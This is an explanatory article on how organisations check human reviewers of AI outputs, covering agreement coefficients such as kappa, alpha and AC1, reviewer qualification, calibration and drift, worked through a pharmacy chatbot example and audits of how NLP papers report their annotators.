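# Human Review of AI Outputs: Reviewer Agreement, Qualification and Calibration

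## What human review of AI outputs is and what a challenge to it would ask

Human review of AI outputs means having people judge what an AI system produces, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary of a patient's record or a proposed decision on a loan. Organisations rely on it because much of this output has no single correct answer to check against. A chatbot can answer one question in many acceptable ways, and a program that compares its wording with a reference answer may miss whether the advice is good. The literature also uses the terms annotator, rater, labeller, coder and grader for the people who do this work, and "reviewer" covers all of them.

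*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, argues that reviewers' verdicts are measurements made by fallible people with an imperfect instrument, and need checking like any other measurement. Organisations often treat these verdicts as the truth and measure the machine against them. Checking the verdicts becomes urgent when an outsider disputes the result.

### Two uses of review

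Human review can measure an AI system's performance or control its individual outputs. When the purpose is measurement, reviewers score a sample of outputs, and the organisation uses the scores to estimate a figure for the system in general, such as the share of its answers that contain an error. No single verdict has to change anything. When the purpose is control, a reviewer checks an output before it takes effect and approves, corrects or stops it.

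Reviewers' mistakes have different effects in sampling and live checking. Suppose a reviewer wrongly fails one harmless answer and wrongly passes one dangerous answer. The percentage of sampled answers that pass is still correct, but in live checking one customer waits unnecessarily and another receives dangerous advice.

A programme in Utah combines both uses. Under a 12-month agreement with the state, the company Legion may let an AI system renew existing prescriptions for certain psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a licensed physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the physician and AI must agree on more than 98% of them. The next 1,000 requests are reviewed after the fact, with a required agreement rate above 99%, and the programme then relies on monthly random samples. These limits allow at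 most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A physician in the first stage can stop a bad renewal, while a later reviewer can count it and perhaps get it corrected, though the patient may already have the medicine by then.

### One review from start to finish

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines, and wants to know how often the answers are unsafe. It draws 200 answers at random from January's conversations. Each answer, together with the customer's question, is an *item*, which is whatever a reviewer gives a single verdict on. An item can also be one output paired with one criterion. If the chain wanted separate verdicts on safety and politeness, the same 200 answers would make 400 items.

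The chain then writes a *rubric*, the criteria and score definitions that reviewers apply. Here, reviewers mark an answer unsafe if a customer who followed it could come to physical harm, or if it leaves out a warning that a pharmacist would give. Otherwise they mark it safe. This definition is unclear when an answer is harmless to most adults but dangerous in pregnancy, and the customer has not mentioned being pregnant. A good rubric has a rule for such cases, usually added after a trial run.

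Two reviewers judge every item separately. To test the reviewers, the chain also adds 20 unmarked answers to the queue, for which two senior pharmacists settled the verdict beforehand. These are *known-answer items*, and many authors call their verdicts "gold labels". The items work only if they resemble the real task, a concern that *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) relays from people who run such projects. If all 20 dealt with overdoses, a reviewer who never notices a harmful combination of drugs would pass. If 18 of the 20 were safe, a reviewer who marked everything safe without reading would score 90%.

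The reviewers agree on 180 of the 200 real items, judging 174 safe and 6 unsafe, and split on the other 20. Settling such splits is called *adjudication*, which may be a third vote, a discussion or a ruling by someone senior. Here, a senior pharmacist reads the 20 answers and finds 6 of them unsafe, which brings the total to 12 unsafe answers in 200, or 6%.

The same 400 reviewers' verdicts would have given a different rate under a different procedure. The rate would have been 13% (26 in 200) if the chain had counted an answer as unsafe whenever either reviewer objected, and 3% if it had required both to object.

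Adjudication can also show why reviewers disagreed, which determines the remedy. Harvey and colleagues separate several causes. Sometimes a reviewer failed to follow the instructions, and correction or more training is enough. If the instructions had no rule for the case, the rubric needs amending and earlier items may need to be judged again. Sometimes the item itself is defective. For example, if the log cut off half of the customer's question, no reviewer could have known the right verdict.

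The chain now puts a sentence on its website: human reviewers found 94% of the chatbot's answers safe.

### Reliability and validity

One of the 174 answers that both reviewers passed was to a customer with a heavy cold who asked how much paracetamol an adult may take. The chatbot gave the correct daily maximum and suggested adding a cold-and-flu remedy at bedtime. Both reviewers looked up the maximum, found that it matched and marked the answer safe. Neither knew that many cold-and-flu remedies also contain paracetamol, so a customer who followed the advice could overdose and damage their liver. Ten more reviewers with the same background would probably have passed the answer too.

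The verdict on this item is reliable but wrong. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and *validity* is the degree to which the measurement captures what it is meant to capture, in this case danger to the customer. Harvey and colleagues stress that agreement is evidence of reliability and that people mistake it for evidence of validity. Reviewers can agree because they share an assumption or all misread an unclear instruction in the same way. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes the medical version of this problem, in which a non-expert finds an answer coherent and reassuring but misses a dangerous omission.

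More knowledgeable reviewers would have caught the problem with the paracetamol answer, but a flawed rubric can also make a review invalid. If the rubric had told reviewers to check only the doses in the answer, a pharmacist who followed it exactly would also have marked the answer safe.

Disagreement is more informative about error than agreement is, at least where each item has one right verdict. When two reviewers split on an answer, one of them is wrong, so the 20 split items contain exactly 20 wrong verdicts. The other 180 items may contain no mistakes or many that both reviewers made, and the count of matching verdicts would be the same either way.

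### Defensible and nominal review

*Defensible review* produces verdicts that can withstand a challenge because records show that the reviewers were consistent, were competent and kept to a steady standard. In *nominal review*, a person takes part but nothing shows that their judgement was reliable or affected the result. These are working definitions, and the law has its own tests of whether human involvement in a decision counts.

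A nominal review differs from a real one in its evidence, so it may still reach the right verdicts. If a pharmacist reads every answer carefully but keeps no record, nobody can later distinguish that review from a careless one. A record can also look excellent and prove little. Utah's threshold, for example, requires physician and AI to agree in more than 98% of cases, but a physician who accepted every AI decision unread would agree with it 100% of the time. To rule that out, an organisation would need further evidence of independent judgement. It could, for example, ask the physician to decide before seeing the AI's decision, or plant a few cases that ought to fail.

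### What a challenger would ask

Suppose a competitor disputes the pharmacy chain's 94%. The US Federal Trade Commission has dealt with a similar claim by Workado, which advertised that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. The Commission charged that Workado lacked proof. Its *Decision and Order* of August 2025, which Workado accepted without admitting the allegations, allows such claims only with adequate evidence. The tests behind them must be "conducted and evaluated in an objective manner by qualified persons", using methods that the profession accepts as accurate and reliable. Workado must also keep its test protocols, test data and statistical analyses. The order binds only Workado and does not deal with human review as such, but it gives some idea of what a regulator might want to see.

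Courts have longer experience with surveys, which also depend on many people following common instructions. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of a reference manual for American judges, lists what the side presenting a survey should be ready to hand over, including the interviewers' written instructions, a name or code linking each interview to its interviewer, and any responses the researchers excluded, with their reasons. It also calls for rules for resolving inconsistencies in the data. The parallel is imperfect because an interviewer records other people's answers, while a reviewer makes a judgement. The pharmacy chain's equivalents are the rubric as it stood in January, each reviewer's verdicts from before adjudication, the senior pharmacist's 20 rulings, and a note of anything the chain threw out.

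A sceptic with those records would probably first ask whether other reviewers would have given the same verdicts. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) calls this property reproducibility, meaning that different observers who apply common instructions to the same material should produce the same data, within a tolerable margin. The chain cannot test every possible replacement for its two reviewers, so it uses the *agreement* between them to estimate reproducibility. Their 90% agreement is a crude estimate because some verdicts would match by chance, and statisticians have coefficients that allow for this.

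The estimate also depends on how the reviewers worked. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, lists practices that raise agreement without making the data more reproducible. These include choosing reviewers who know each other well or have a stake in the outcome, training them thoroughly but keeping no record of the training, and letting them settle doubts by consensus. If the chain's two reviewers discussed the hard answers with each other, their agreement is weaker evidence of what a stranger with the same rubric would have decided.

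The sceptic would next ask whether these reviewers were able to judge at all. The proposed answer is *qualification*, which means evidence that a reviewer has the knowledge and skill to judge these items with this rubric. A pharmacist's licence is good evidence that its holder knows about drug interactions, but weaker evidence that they will apply the chain's definition of "unsafe" rather than their own. Known-answer items test both together, but luck affects scores on a short test a lot. A reviewer who gets 80% of verdicts right has about a one-in-five chance of scoring 18 or better out of 20. Krippendorff considers comparison with a trusted standard stronger evidence than agreement between reviewers, but concedes that such standards are rarely available. The chain uses reviewers because it doesn't already know the right verdict on every answer.

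The sceptic's last question is whether results from different times can be compared. Suppose the chain repeats the exercise in June with 200 new answers and finds 3% unsafe, half the January rate. The chatbot may have improved, but the reviewers may also have become more lenient after several thousand answers, or new staff may have replaced them. A change in the system and a change in the reviewers' standard are both usually called *drift*, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell them apart. Live checking is affected too, since a customer in June may get an answer that a reviewer would have stopped in January.

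The proposed remedy is *calibration*, which means bringing reviewers to a common standard and keeping them there. (In forecasting, the same word means the match between stated probabilities and outcomes.) The chain could put some of January's answers back into June's queue and check whether the verdicts change. Krippendorff calls a reviewer's consistency over time *stability* and considers it weaker evidence than agreement between reviewers. This makes sense because the reviewers who passed the paracetamol answer in January would be perfectly consistent if they passed it again in June.

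Agreement, qualification and calibration are therefore the three requirements for a defensible review. Whether they are enough is a question for evidence, and there are reasons to doubt it. Qualified reviewers may disagree with one another, which leaves the organisation to choose between experts. The requirements can also conflict. Reviewers often reach a common standard by discussing difficult items together, which makes their agreement look better than it is. An organisation that calibrates its reviewers this way would have to show that the rubric contains the standard they reached, so that a newcomer could learn it from there.

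## How agreement between reviewers is calculated

An agreement coefficient summarises how often reviewers give the same verdict on the same items. Most coefficients adjust for the matches expected by chance, but they estimate chance so differently that two well-known coefficients can give 0.29 and 0.91 for the same verdicts. Anyone who calculates the lower figure could challenge an organisation that publishes only the higher one.

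Suppose the pharmacy chain draws another 200 chatbot answers, and two reviewers, A and B, judge each one separately:

| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| **A: unsafe** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **Total** | 188 | 12 | 200 |

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of items, here 184 out of 200, or 92%. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing coefficients, James (2026) considers it a useful baseline but warns that it can overstate reliability, especially when one label is much more common than the others.

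To see why, suppose that A and B had each marked a random 6% of the answers unsafe without reading them. Both would have said "safe" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the answers and "unsafe" on another 0.36%, so they would have agreed on 88.72%. Their actual agreement of 92% is only a little higher.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses this improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

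kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the 200 answers, kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement that independent verdicts would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose instead that unsafe answers had been as common as safe ones. Both reviewers say "safe" on 92 answers and "unsafe" on another 92. They disagree on 16, and each reviewer says "unsafe" on 8 of those, as before. Percent agreement is still 92%, but each reviewer now uses each label half of the time, so expected agreement is only 50% and kappa is (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84.

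Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreements, which makes the difference between the two batches easier to understand. The reviewers disagreed 16 times in each batch, but random verdicts would have produced about 22.6 disagreements in the first and 100 in the second. The reviewers therefore had 29% fewer disagreements than expected in the first batch and 84% fewer in the second.

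Kappa also reflects agreement on the rare label, which percent agreement hides. In the first batch, reviewer A marked 12 answers unsafe, and B agreed on only 4 of them, a third. When both reviewers use a label at the same rate *p* and one of them applies it to an answer, the chance that the other does too is *p* + kappa × (1 − *p*). This is 0.06 + 0.29 × 0.94 = 0.33 in the first batch and 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.50 = 0.92 in the balanced batch.

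### Coefficients for other designs

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) restricts Cohen's kappa to cases where the same two reviewers judge every item and choose between unordered labels. Published evaluations often ignore this restriction. One reason for this restriction is that Cohen calculated the agreement expected by chance from how often each reviewer uses each label. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, uses the average of the two reviewers' rates instead.

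The two coefficients differ when one reviewer is stricter than the other. If the same reviewer had raised the objection in all 20 cases where the reviewers disagreed in the chain's January review, Cohen's kappa would be 0.34 and Scott's pi 0.32. The gap is small, but it is awkward that Cohen's kappa is higher because the reviewers differ in strictness. Scott's pi, which pools the reviewers' rates, better suits a sceptic who asks whether other reviewers would have given the same verdicts, since the sceptic is treating reviewers as interchangeable.

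**Fleiss' kappa** extends the pooled version to three or more reviewers. Its observed agreement is the share of reviewer pairs that match, averaged over the items. When three reviewers split two to one, one of the three pairs matches. Suppose a third reviewer joins A and B, and the three all say "safe" on 178 answers, all say "unsafe" on 3, and split on the other 19. Observed agreement is (181 + 19/3) / 200 = 93.7%. They gave 33 "unsafe" verdicts out of 600, or 5.5%, so expected agreement is 0.055² + 0.945² = 89.6%, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.39. Different people may judge different items, as long as every item gets the same number of verdicts.

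**Krippendorff's alpha** also handles missing verdicts and ordered scales. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and the user chooses how to measure the disagreement between two scores. For unordered labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores from 1 to 5, users usually choose the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa also count larger differences more heavily, but only for two reviewers. Caban points out that if every mismatch counts the same, a safety score looks equally unreliable whether reviewers differ by one point or by four. An item with only one score drops out of the calculation because there is no second score to compare it with.

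Alpha pools the reviewers' verdicts, so its two-reviewer version is closer to Scott's and Fleiss' coefficients than to Cohen's kappa, with which James equates it. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, derive the exact relationship for complete data. Alpha's expected disagreement is larger than that of those coefficients by a factor of *M* / (*M* − 1), where *M* is the total number of verdicts. With 400 verdicts the correction is negligible, and alpha for the first batch also rounds to 0.29. With 20 verdicts the factor would be about 1.05.

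**The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC)** is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + reviewer variance + error variance)

Suppose A scores five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 10 for helpfulness, and B scores the same answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The item variance is 2.5, the reviewer variance is 0.5, and there is no other error, so the ICC is 2.5 / 3.0 = 0.83. A second version of the ICC measures only consistency and leaves out the reviewer variance. By that version the two reviewers score a perfect 1.00, because they rank and space the answers identically. B's steady generosity doesn't matter if the chain only wants to know which answers are best. If answers need a 5 to pass, however, one of the five passes with B and fails with A. (Many-facet Rasch models can estimate such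 differences in severity and correct for them.)

James lists six forms of the ICC, with two for each of three designs. One is for a single reviewer's score and the other is for the average of several reviewers' scores. ICC(1) is used when each item has a different random set of reviewers. ICC(2) and ICC(3) are used when the same reviewers score every item. ICC(2) treats those reviewers as a sample from a larger population, while ICC(3) applies when only those reviewers are of interest. If a report gives "the ICC" without naming the form, readers can't tell whether the result applies to other reviewers.

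The table below matches coefficients to designs. It includes Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa for batches in which one label is rare.

| Coefficient | Reviewers | Scale | Missing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any pair, fixed or rotating | Labels | Skips incomplete pairs |
| Cohen's kappa | Two, fixed | Unordered labels, or ordered ones with weights | Not allowed |
| Fleiss' kappa | Same number for each item, fixed or rotating | Unordered labels | Not allowed |
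| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, fixed or rotating, number may vary | Any, with a suitable distance | Allowed |
| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Two or more | Unordered labels (AC1), ordered or numerical (AC2) | Extended versions only |
| ICC | Rotating for ICC(1), fixed for ICC(2) and ICC(3) | Numerical | Not allowed in the standard forms |

### The dispute over rare labels

Most answers from a usable AI system are acceptable, so reviewers of AI outputs routinely face the rare-label problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of AI models that act as safety reviewers, describes lopsided labels as common in safety evaluation. It reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa because these chance-corrected figures can be low even when verdicts nearly always match.

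In an extreme example from *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored AI models for satellite and map data on several attributes. They agreed on 13 out of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, but the reported kappa was 0.00 for both. The first zero is correct, because kappa is always zero when one rater gives every item the same score and the other does not. The second is a convention, because when both raters give the same single score to every item, expected agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

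As a remedy, the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). AC1 keeps the form of kappa but replaces the expected agreement. For two labels, one of which reviewers use at an average rate *p*, the new term is 2*p*(1 − *p*). One interpretation is that reviewers agree by chance only when they guess. The term is then the product of 4*p*(1 − *p*), which estimates how often reviewers guess, and the one-in-two chance that a guess matches. The estimate of guessing is close to zero when nearly all verdicts are the same. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, the expected agreement in AC1 cannot exceed 0.5, whereas in kappa it can approach 1.

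In the first batch of 200 answers, AC1's expected agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91. In the balanced batch, expected agreement is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa. A simpler alternative, PABAK, always sets expected agreement at 0.5, which gives 0.84 for both batches.

Supporters of AC1 can point out that kappa changes even when the reviewers' skill does not. If two reviewers each judge 95% of safe answers and 95% of unsafe answers correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, their kappa will be about 0.81 when half of the answers are unsafe but about 0.49 when 6% are. The reviewers are equally accurate in both cases, so the drop looks like a fault in the coefficient. Agreeing that something is absent can also take skill. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers who go through a checklist of possible defects and rightly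 leave almost every box empty.

The main objection to AC1 is that careless reviewers can score highly on it. Two reviewers who each mark a random 6% of answers unsafe without reading them have a kappa of about 0 but an AC1 of about 0.87. If both mark every answer safe, their AC1 is 1, the maximum. Menzner and Leidner show that AC1 and PABAK can both be positive for reviewers who choose labels independently at random, so a high value does not prove that the reviewers read the answers.

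In the example of the equally accurate reviewers, the lower kappa reflects the fact that their "unsafe" verdicts are much less trustworthy when unsafe answers are rare. When half of the answers are unsafe, 95% of the answers that such a reviewer flags are unsafe. When only 6% are unsafe, the share falls to about 55%, because there are many more safe answers to flag by mistake.

The same split appears in real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 paid contractors graded documents returned by search systems. When asked whether a document fully resolved the searcher's need, they answered yes in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa for these answers was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. Both figures imply a raw agreement of about 88%, and that when one contractor said yes, another would say yes a little less than half of the time. The AC1 figure would therefore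 badly mislead anyone who wanted to use the "yes" answers individually.

For most reviews of AI outputs, kappa or alpha therefore seems the better main figure to report, since the aim is usually to find the rare bad output. If the aim is instead to know how often reviewers give the same verdict, percent agreement shows this more plainly than AC1 does. Menzner and Leidner treat the coefficients as measures of different things and do not pick a best one. They advise researchers to name their main coefficient in advance, then report raw agreement, the rate of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. With two reviewers and two labels, an organisation can also easily publish the four counts (180, 4, 8 and 8), so that anyone who disputes the result can calculate any of these coefficients.

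### The gain from averaging several reviewers

The contractors in Schmidt and colleagues' study also gave each document an overall grade from 0 to 4. Alpha was 0.571 for a single contractor's grade. The researchers used the average grade from at least three contractors, which had a reliability of 0.802.

The improvement comes from errors that partly cancel. Suppose each score is the item's true value plus a random error that is unrelated to other reviewers' errors. For a single score, reliability *r* is the item variance divided by the sum of the item variance and the error variance. Averaging *k* scores leaves the item variance unchanged and divides the error variance by *k*. If the total variance of a single score is 1, the item variance is *r* and the error variance is 1 − *r*, so the reliability of the average is

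*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. The single-score ICC in Schmidt and colleagues' study was 0.572. For three reviewers the formula gives (3 × 0.572) / (1 + 2 × 0.572) = 0.80, in line with the reported figure.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity of meaning. A single rating had a reliability of 0.590, and the average of all 13 had 0.950. They then repeated the rating process twice with new raters. The averages from the two repeats agreed at 0.940, while single ratings agreed at 0.574. The formula's predictions from two ratings per word pair were close to the measured reliability for averages of up to 13 ratings.

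The formula also shows that adding reviewers brings quickly diminishing returns. With a starting value of 0.572, it takes three reviewers to reach 0.80, seven to reach 0.90 and fifteen to reach 0.95.

The relevant reliability figure depends on how the organisation uses the scores. If it averages three reviewers' scores, it should use the reliability of that average. If one physician approves each prescription, the single-reviewer figure applies, however many physicians work there. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both, because the single-reviewer figure describes the rating process and the other describes the resulting data. If only the reliability of the average is reported, a large panel can make a poor rubric hard to detect. For example, sixteen reviewers with a single-reviewer reliability of only 0.20 would produce an average with a reliability of 0.80.

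Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes on yes-or-no questions, so an organisation that decides by vote would have to repeat the review or simulate repeats from its existing data. Averaging removes only errors that differ between reviewers, so the formula would count a shared mistake, like the one about paracetamol, as part of the true value.

### Confidence intervals

A kappa from 200 answers is an estimate, and another 200 answers would give a somewhat different one. A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that, across repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. With the standard large-sample formula, the interval is about 0.04 to 0.54 for the first batch's kappa of 0.29, and a narrower 0.76 to 0.92 for the balanced batch's kappa of 0.84.

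Both batches contain 200 answers, but the first kappa depends mostly on the 20 answers that at least one reviewer marked unsafe. If A and B had each changed one verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" to match the other, kappa would have been 0.42 instead of 0.29. An organisation therefore needs many more items to measure agreement reliably when failures are rare than when they are common.

AC1 for the first batch has a much narrower interval, roughly 0.86 to 0.96. It doesn't overlap with the interval for kappa, even though both are calculated from the same verdicts, because a confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for the choice of coefficient. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less between samples than kappa did. That is an advantage, but AC1 and kappa estimate different quantities.

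Many researchers use a *bootstrap* instead of a formula. A computer draws 200 answers at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the coefficient. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The computer has to redraw related items as a group. Schmidt and colleagues redrew whole search queries rather than single documents, because documents for the same query are related, and found an interval of 0.535 to 0.604 for their alpha of 0.571. If the pharmacy chain sampled several answers from one conversation, it would need to redraw whole conversations.

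Software can also calculate confidence intervals incorrectly. Gwet argues in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a widely used variance formula for Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals. SPSS and an R package had both implemented that formula.

A deeper problem is that these intervals usually allow for a different sample of items but not a different sample of reviewers. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, criticised every variance formula then in the literature for this. The interval around A and B's kappa describes how well A and B would agree on other answers. It gives little information about how well other reviewers would agree, even if A and B judged another thousand answers.

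### Where the thresholds come from

The most familiar labels for kappa values come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They offered no evidence for these boundaries. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the scale was arbitrary but recommended it as a useful guideline. Many journals and researchers have since treated about 0.6 as a pass mark.

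On this scale, A and B's kappa of 0.29 is "fair". Their AC1 of 0.91 would be "almost perfect", but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the labels are inappropriate for AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's.

Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter and come from his textbook on content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories. He treats an alpha of at least 0.800 as sufficient for reliable conclusions and 0.667 as the lowest value for tentative ones. These are conventions too, but he argues that the minimum should be higher when a wrong conclusion would have more serious consequences.

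Caban turns that idea into three tiers for the evaluation of AI agents:

| Purpose of the scores | Minimum alpha | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring what a system can do | 0.67 | Krippendorff's minimum |
| Scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk | 0.70 | Caban's proposal |
| Deciding on deployment, compliance or reports to regulators | 0.80 | Caban's proposal |

The tiers do require an organisation to state what its scores are for before it calls them reliable. But the middle tier is hard to justify, because it seems odd that safety scoring should need only slightly more agreement than exploration. If reviewers mark 6% of answers unsafe, an alpha of 0.67 means that when one reviewer marks an answer unsafe, another agrees about 69% of the time. An alpha of 0.70 raises that to about 72%. Caban also uses 0.70 as the minimum for a separate check on simulated users, and there describes it as a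 round-number convention. The top tier is no stricter than what Krippendorff already expects for any firm conclusion.

In Caban's own study, Caban and three AI models coded published papers by whether they had used a suitable coefficient. This was a difficult judgement, and their alpha was 0.536, below even the lowest tier. Caban therefore reported the result as a range instead of a single percentage. Caban advises organisations that cannot reach the minimum to conclude that what they are measuring is not defined clearly enough, and not to lower the threshold.

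It is also unsettled whether the cutoff should apply to agreement between single scores or between panel averages. Wong and Paritosh ask whether the usual cutoffs should apply to averages or whether averages need their own. Schmidt and colleagues' grades would fall short of Caban's lowest tier as single scores, but as panel averages they would just reach the number for the highest.

### Replication with a second panel

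Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) argue in *Cross-replication Reliability* that fixed cutoffs for agreement coefficients suit an older kind of research, in which two graduate students followed detailed instructions and worked on balanced material. Many projects now involve large, varied groups of reviewers, subjective questions and rare events. Any of these may lower the coefficient, as may poor work, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone. Wong and colleagues propose having a second panel judge the same items and using its results as the benchmark.

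They introduce a coefficient called cross-kappa for this purpose. It works like kappa, except that each pair of verdicts contains one from each panel:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between panels / expected disagreement between panels)

Observed disagreement is the average over pairs of verdicts on the same item, and expected disagreement is the average over pairs drawn from any two items. Two panels with a lot of internal disagreement will also disagree with each other, so a second formula adjusts for this:

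normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(reliability of panel X × reliability of panel Y)

A value near 1 means that the second panel behaves like a repeat of the first.

Wong and colleagues applied both measures to four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, from panels in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Three of the emotion labels gave very different results:

| Label and panels | Agreement within each panel | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
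|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment: Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

The contentment result is the strongest evidence against fixed cutoffs. The Kuala Lumpur panel's 0.64 would pass the common 0.6 threshold, but the panel had no detectable agreement with the Mexico City panel about which faces looked content. A confidence interval based on Kuala Lumpur alone would not have revealed this. The low figures for awe seem to come mainly from the label itself, since both panels struggled with it and their judgements were still fairly similar overall.

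Wong and colleagues suggest that organisations that can't repeat a whole review give a random sample of its items to a trusted panel, such as medical experts, and collect at least two verdicts on each. If the ordinary reviewers agree with one another much more than the experts do, they may have colluded or followed an oversimplified rubric. If they agree much less, the rubric may be unclear or some reviewers may lack the necessary skill. The pharmacy chain could use senior pharmacists as its panel, but with about 6% of answers unsafe, a random sample of 50 would contain only about three unsafe ones. Wong and colleagues say that how the method behaves with very rare labels needs more study and that it still lacks well-tested confidence intervals.

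Replication can't fully replace a minimum standard. The normalised value of 0.69 for awe shows that the two panels were alike, but agreement inside each panel was only 0.12, so a single reviewer's verdict on awe is nearly worthless for judging one video. An organisation that relies on single verdicts, as live checking does, needs a minimum for single-reviewer reliability as well as evidence that the verdicts carry over to other reviewers.

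The choice of second panel matters as much as the formula, because cross-kappa counts any mistake that both panels share as agreement.

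## What published evaluations report about their reviewers

Anyone who wants to recalculate an agreement figure or repeat a review with a second panel depends on what the original researchers published. Several teams have audited research papers to find out how much detail they usually report. These audits mostly cover natural-language processing, the field that builds and tests language software. They can count only what authors wrote down, so they can't distinguish authors who trained their reviewers without mentioning it from authors who gave no training. They also leave out reviews that companies never publish.

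### The baseline from dataset papers

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 314 of them, people had labelled, written or checked the data. Dataset labelling is a useful baseline for judging AI outputs because both rely on several people applying the same instructions, though the tasks differ somewhat.

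About 52% of the papers with human annotators reported an agreement figure. Roughly one in nine of those used percent agreement alone, and Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals. Around half gave the value without interpreting it, and some of the others described values below 0.3 as reasonable.

The papers reported even less about the reviewers themselves. Only 18% mentioned training, 18% a qualification test and 9% known-answer items. For 46% of the labelling datasets, readers could not tell how disagreements were settled. That omission matters because the method can change the result substantially. In the pharmacy chain's January review, the unsafe rate ranged from 3% to 13% depending on the rule for split verdicts.

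Many authors also checked too few items. For TACRED, a dataset of relations between entities named in text, the creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% of the labels were wrong. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and found that 23.9% were wrong. Klie and colleagues use the case to argue for larger samples, but a random sample of 300 has a margin of error of only about three percentage points here, far too small to explain the gap. The two teams probably applied different standards, or the 300 items were not typical.

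In Klie and colleagues' study, one author coded all 591 papers alone, with repeated rounds of checking, so agreement with a second reader cannot be calculated. This matters most for the overall grades, which put about 30% of the papers in the lowest class, "subpar". Klie and colleagues consider their figures optimistic because the sample favours popular datasets from leading conferences. Education research seems no better. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of research on AI in higher education in which 51.5% of the articles had no reliability measure or coding protocol.

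### Evaluations compared with datasets

A newer and larger audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), separates papers that build datasets from papers that evaluate models. For the audit, an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

For 90.4% of the tasks, authors stated how they recruited reviewers; for 86.5%, what expertise the reviewers had; and for 86.0%, how many items the reviewers judged. They released the guidelines for only 34.1%, and mentioned the reviewers' language proficiency for 24.0% and training for 18.7%. Readers can therefore usually tell whether the reviewers were, for example, crowd workers or doctoral students, but not whether anyone taught them to use the rubric.

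Throughout the period, authors reported less when people judged a model's outputs than when people built a dataset. They more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that includes questions about annotation. Reporting had already been improving since 2018, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain from the checklist. Reporting improved more slowly afterwards, but their data cannot show whether the checklist contributed to the slowdown.

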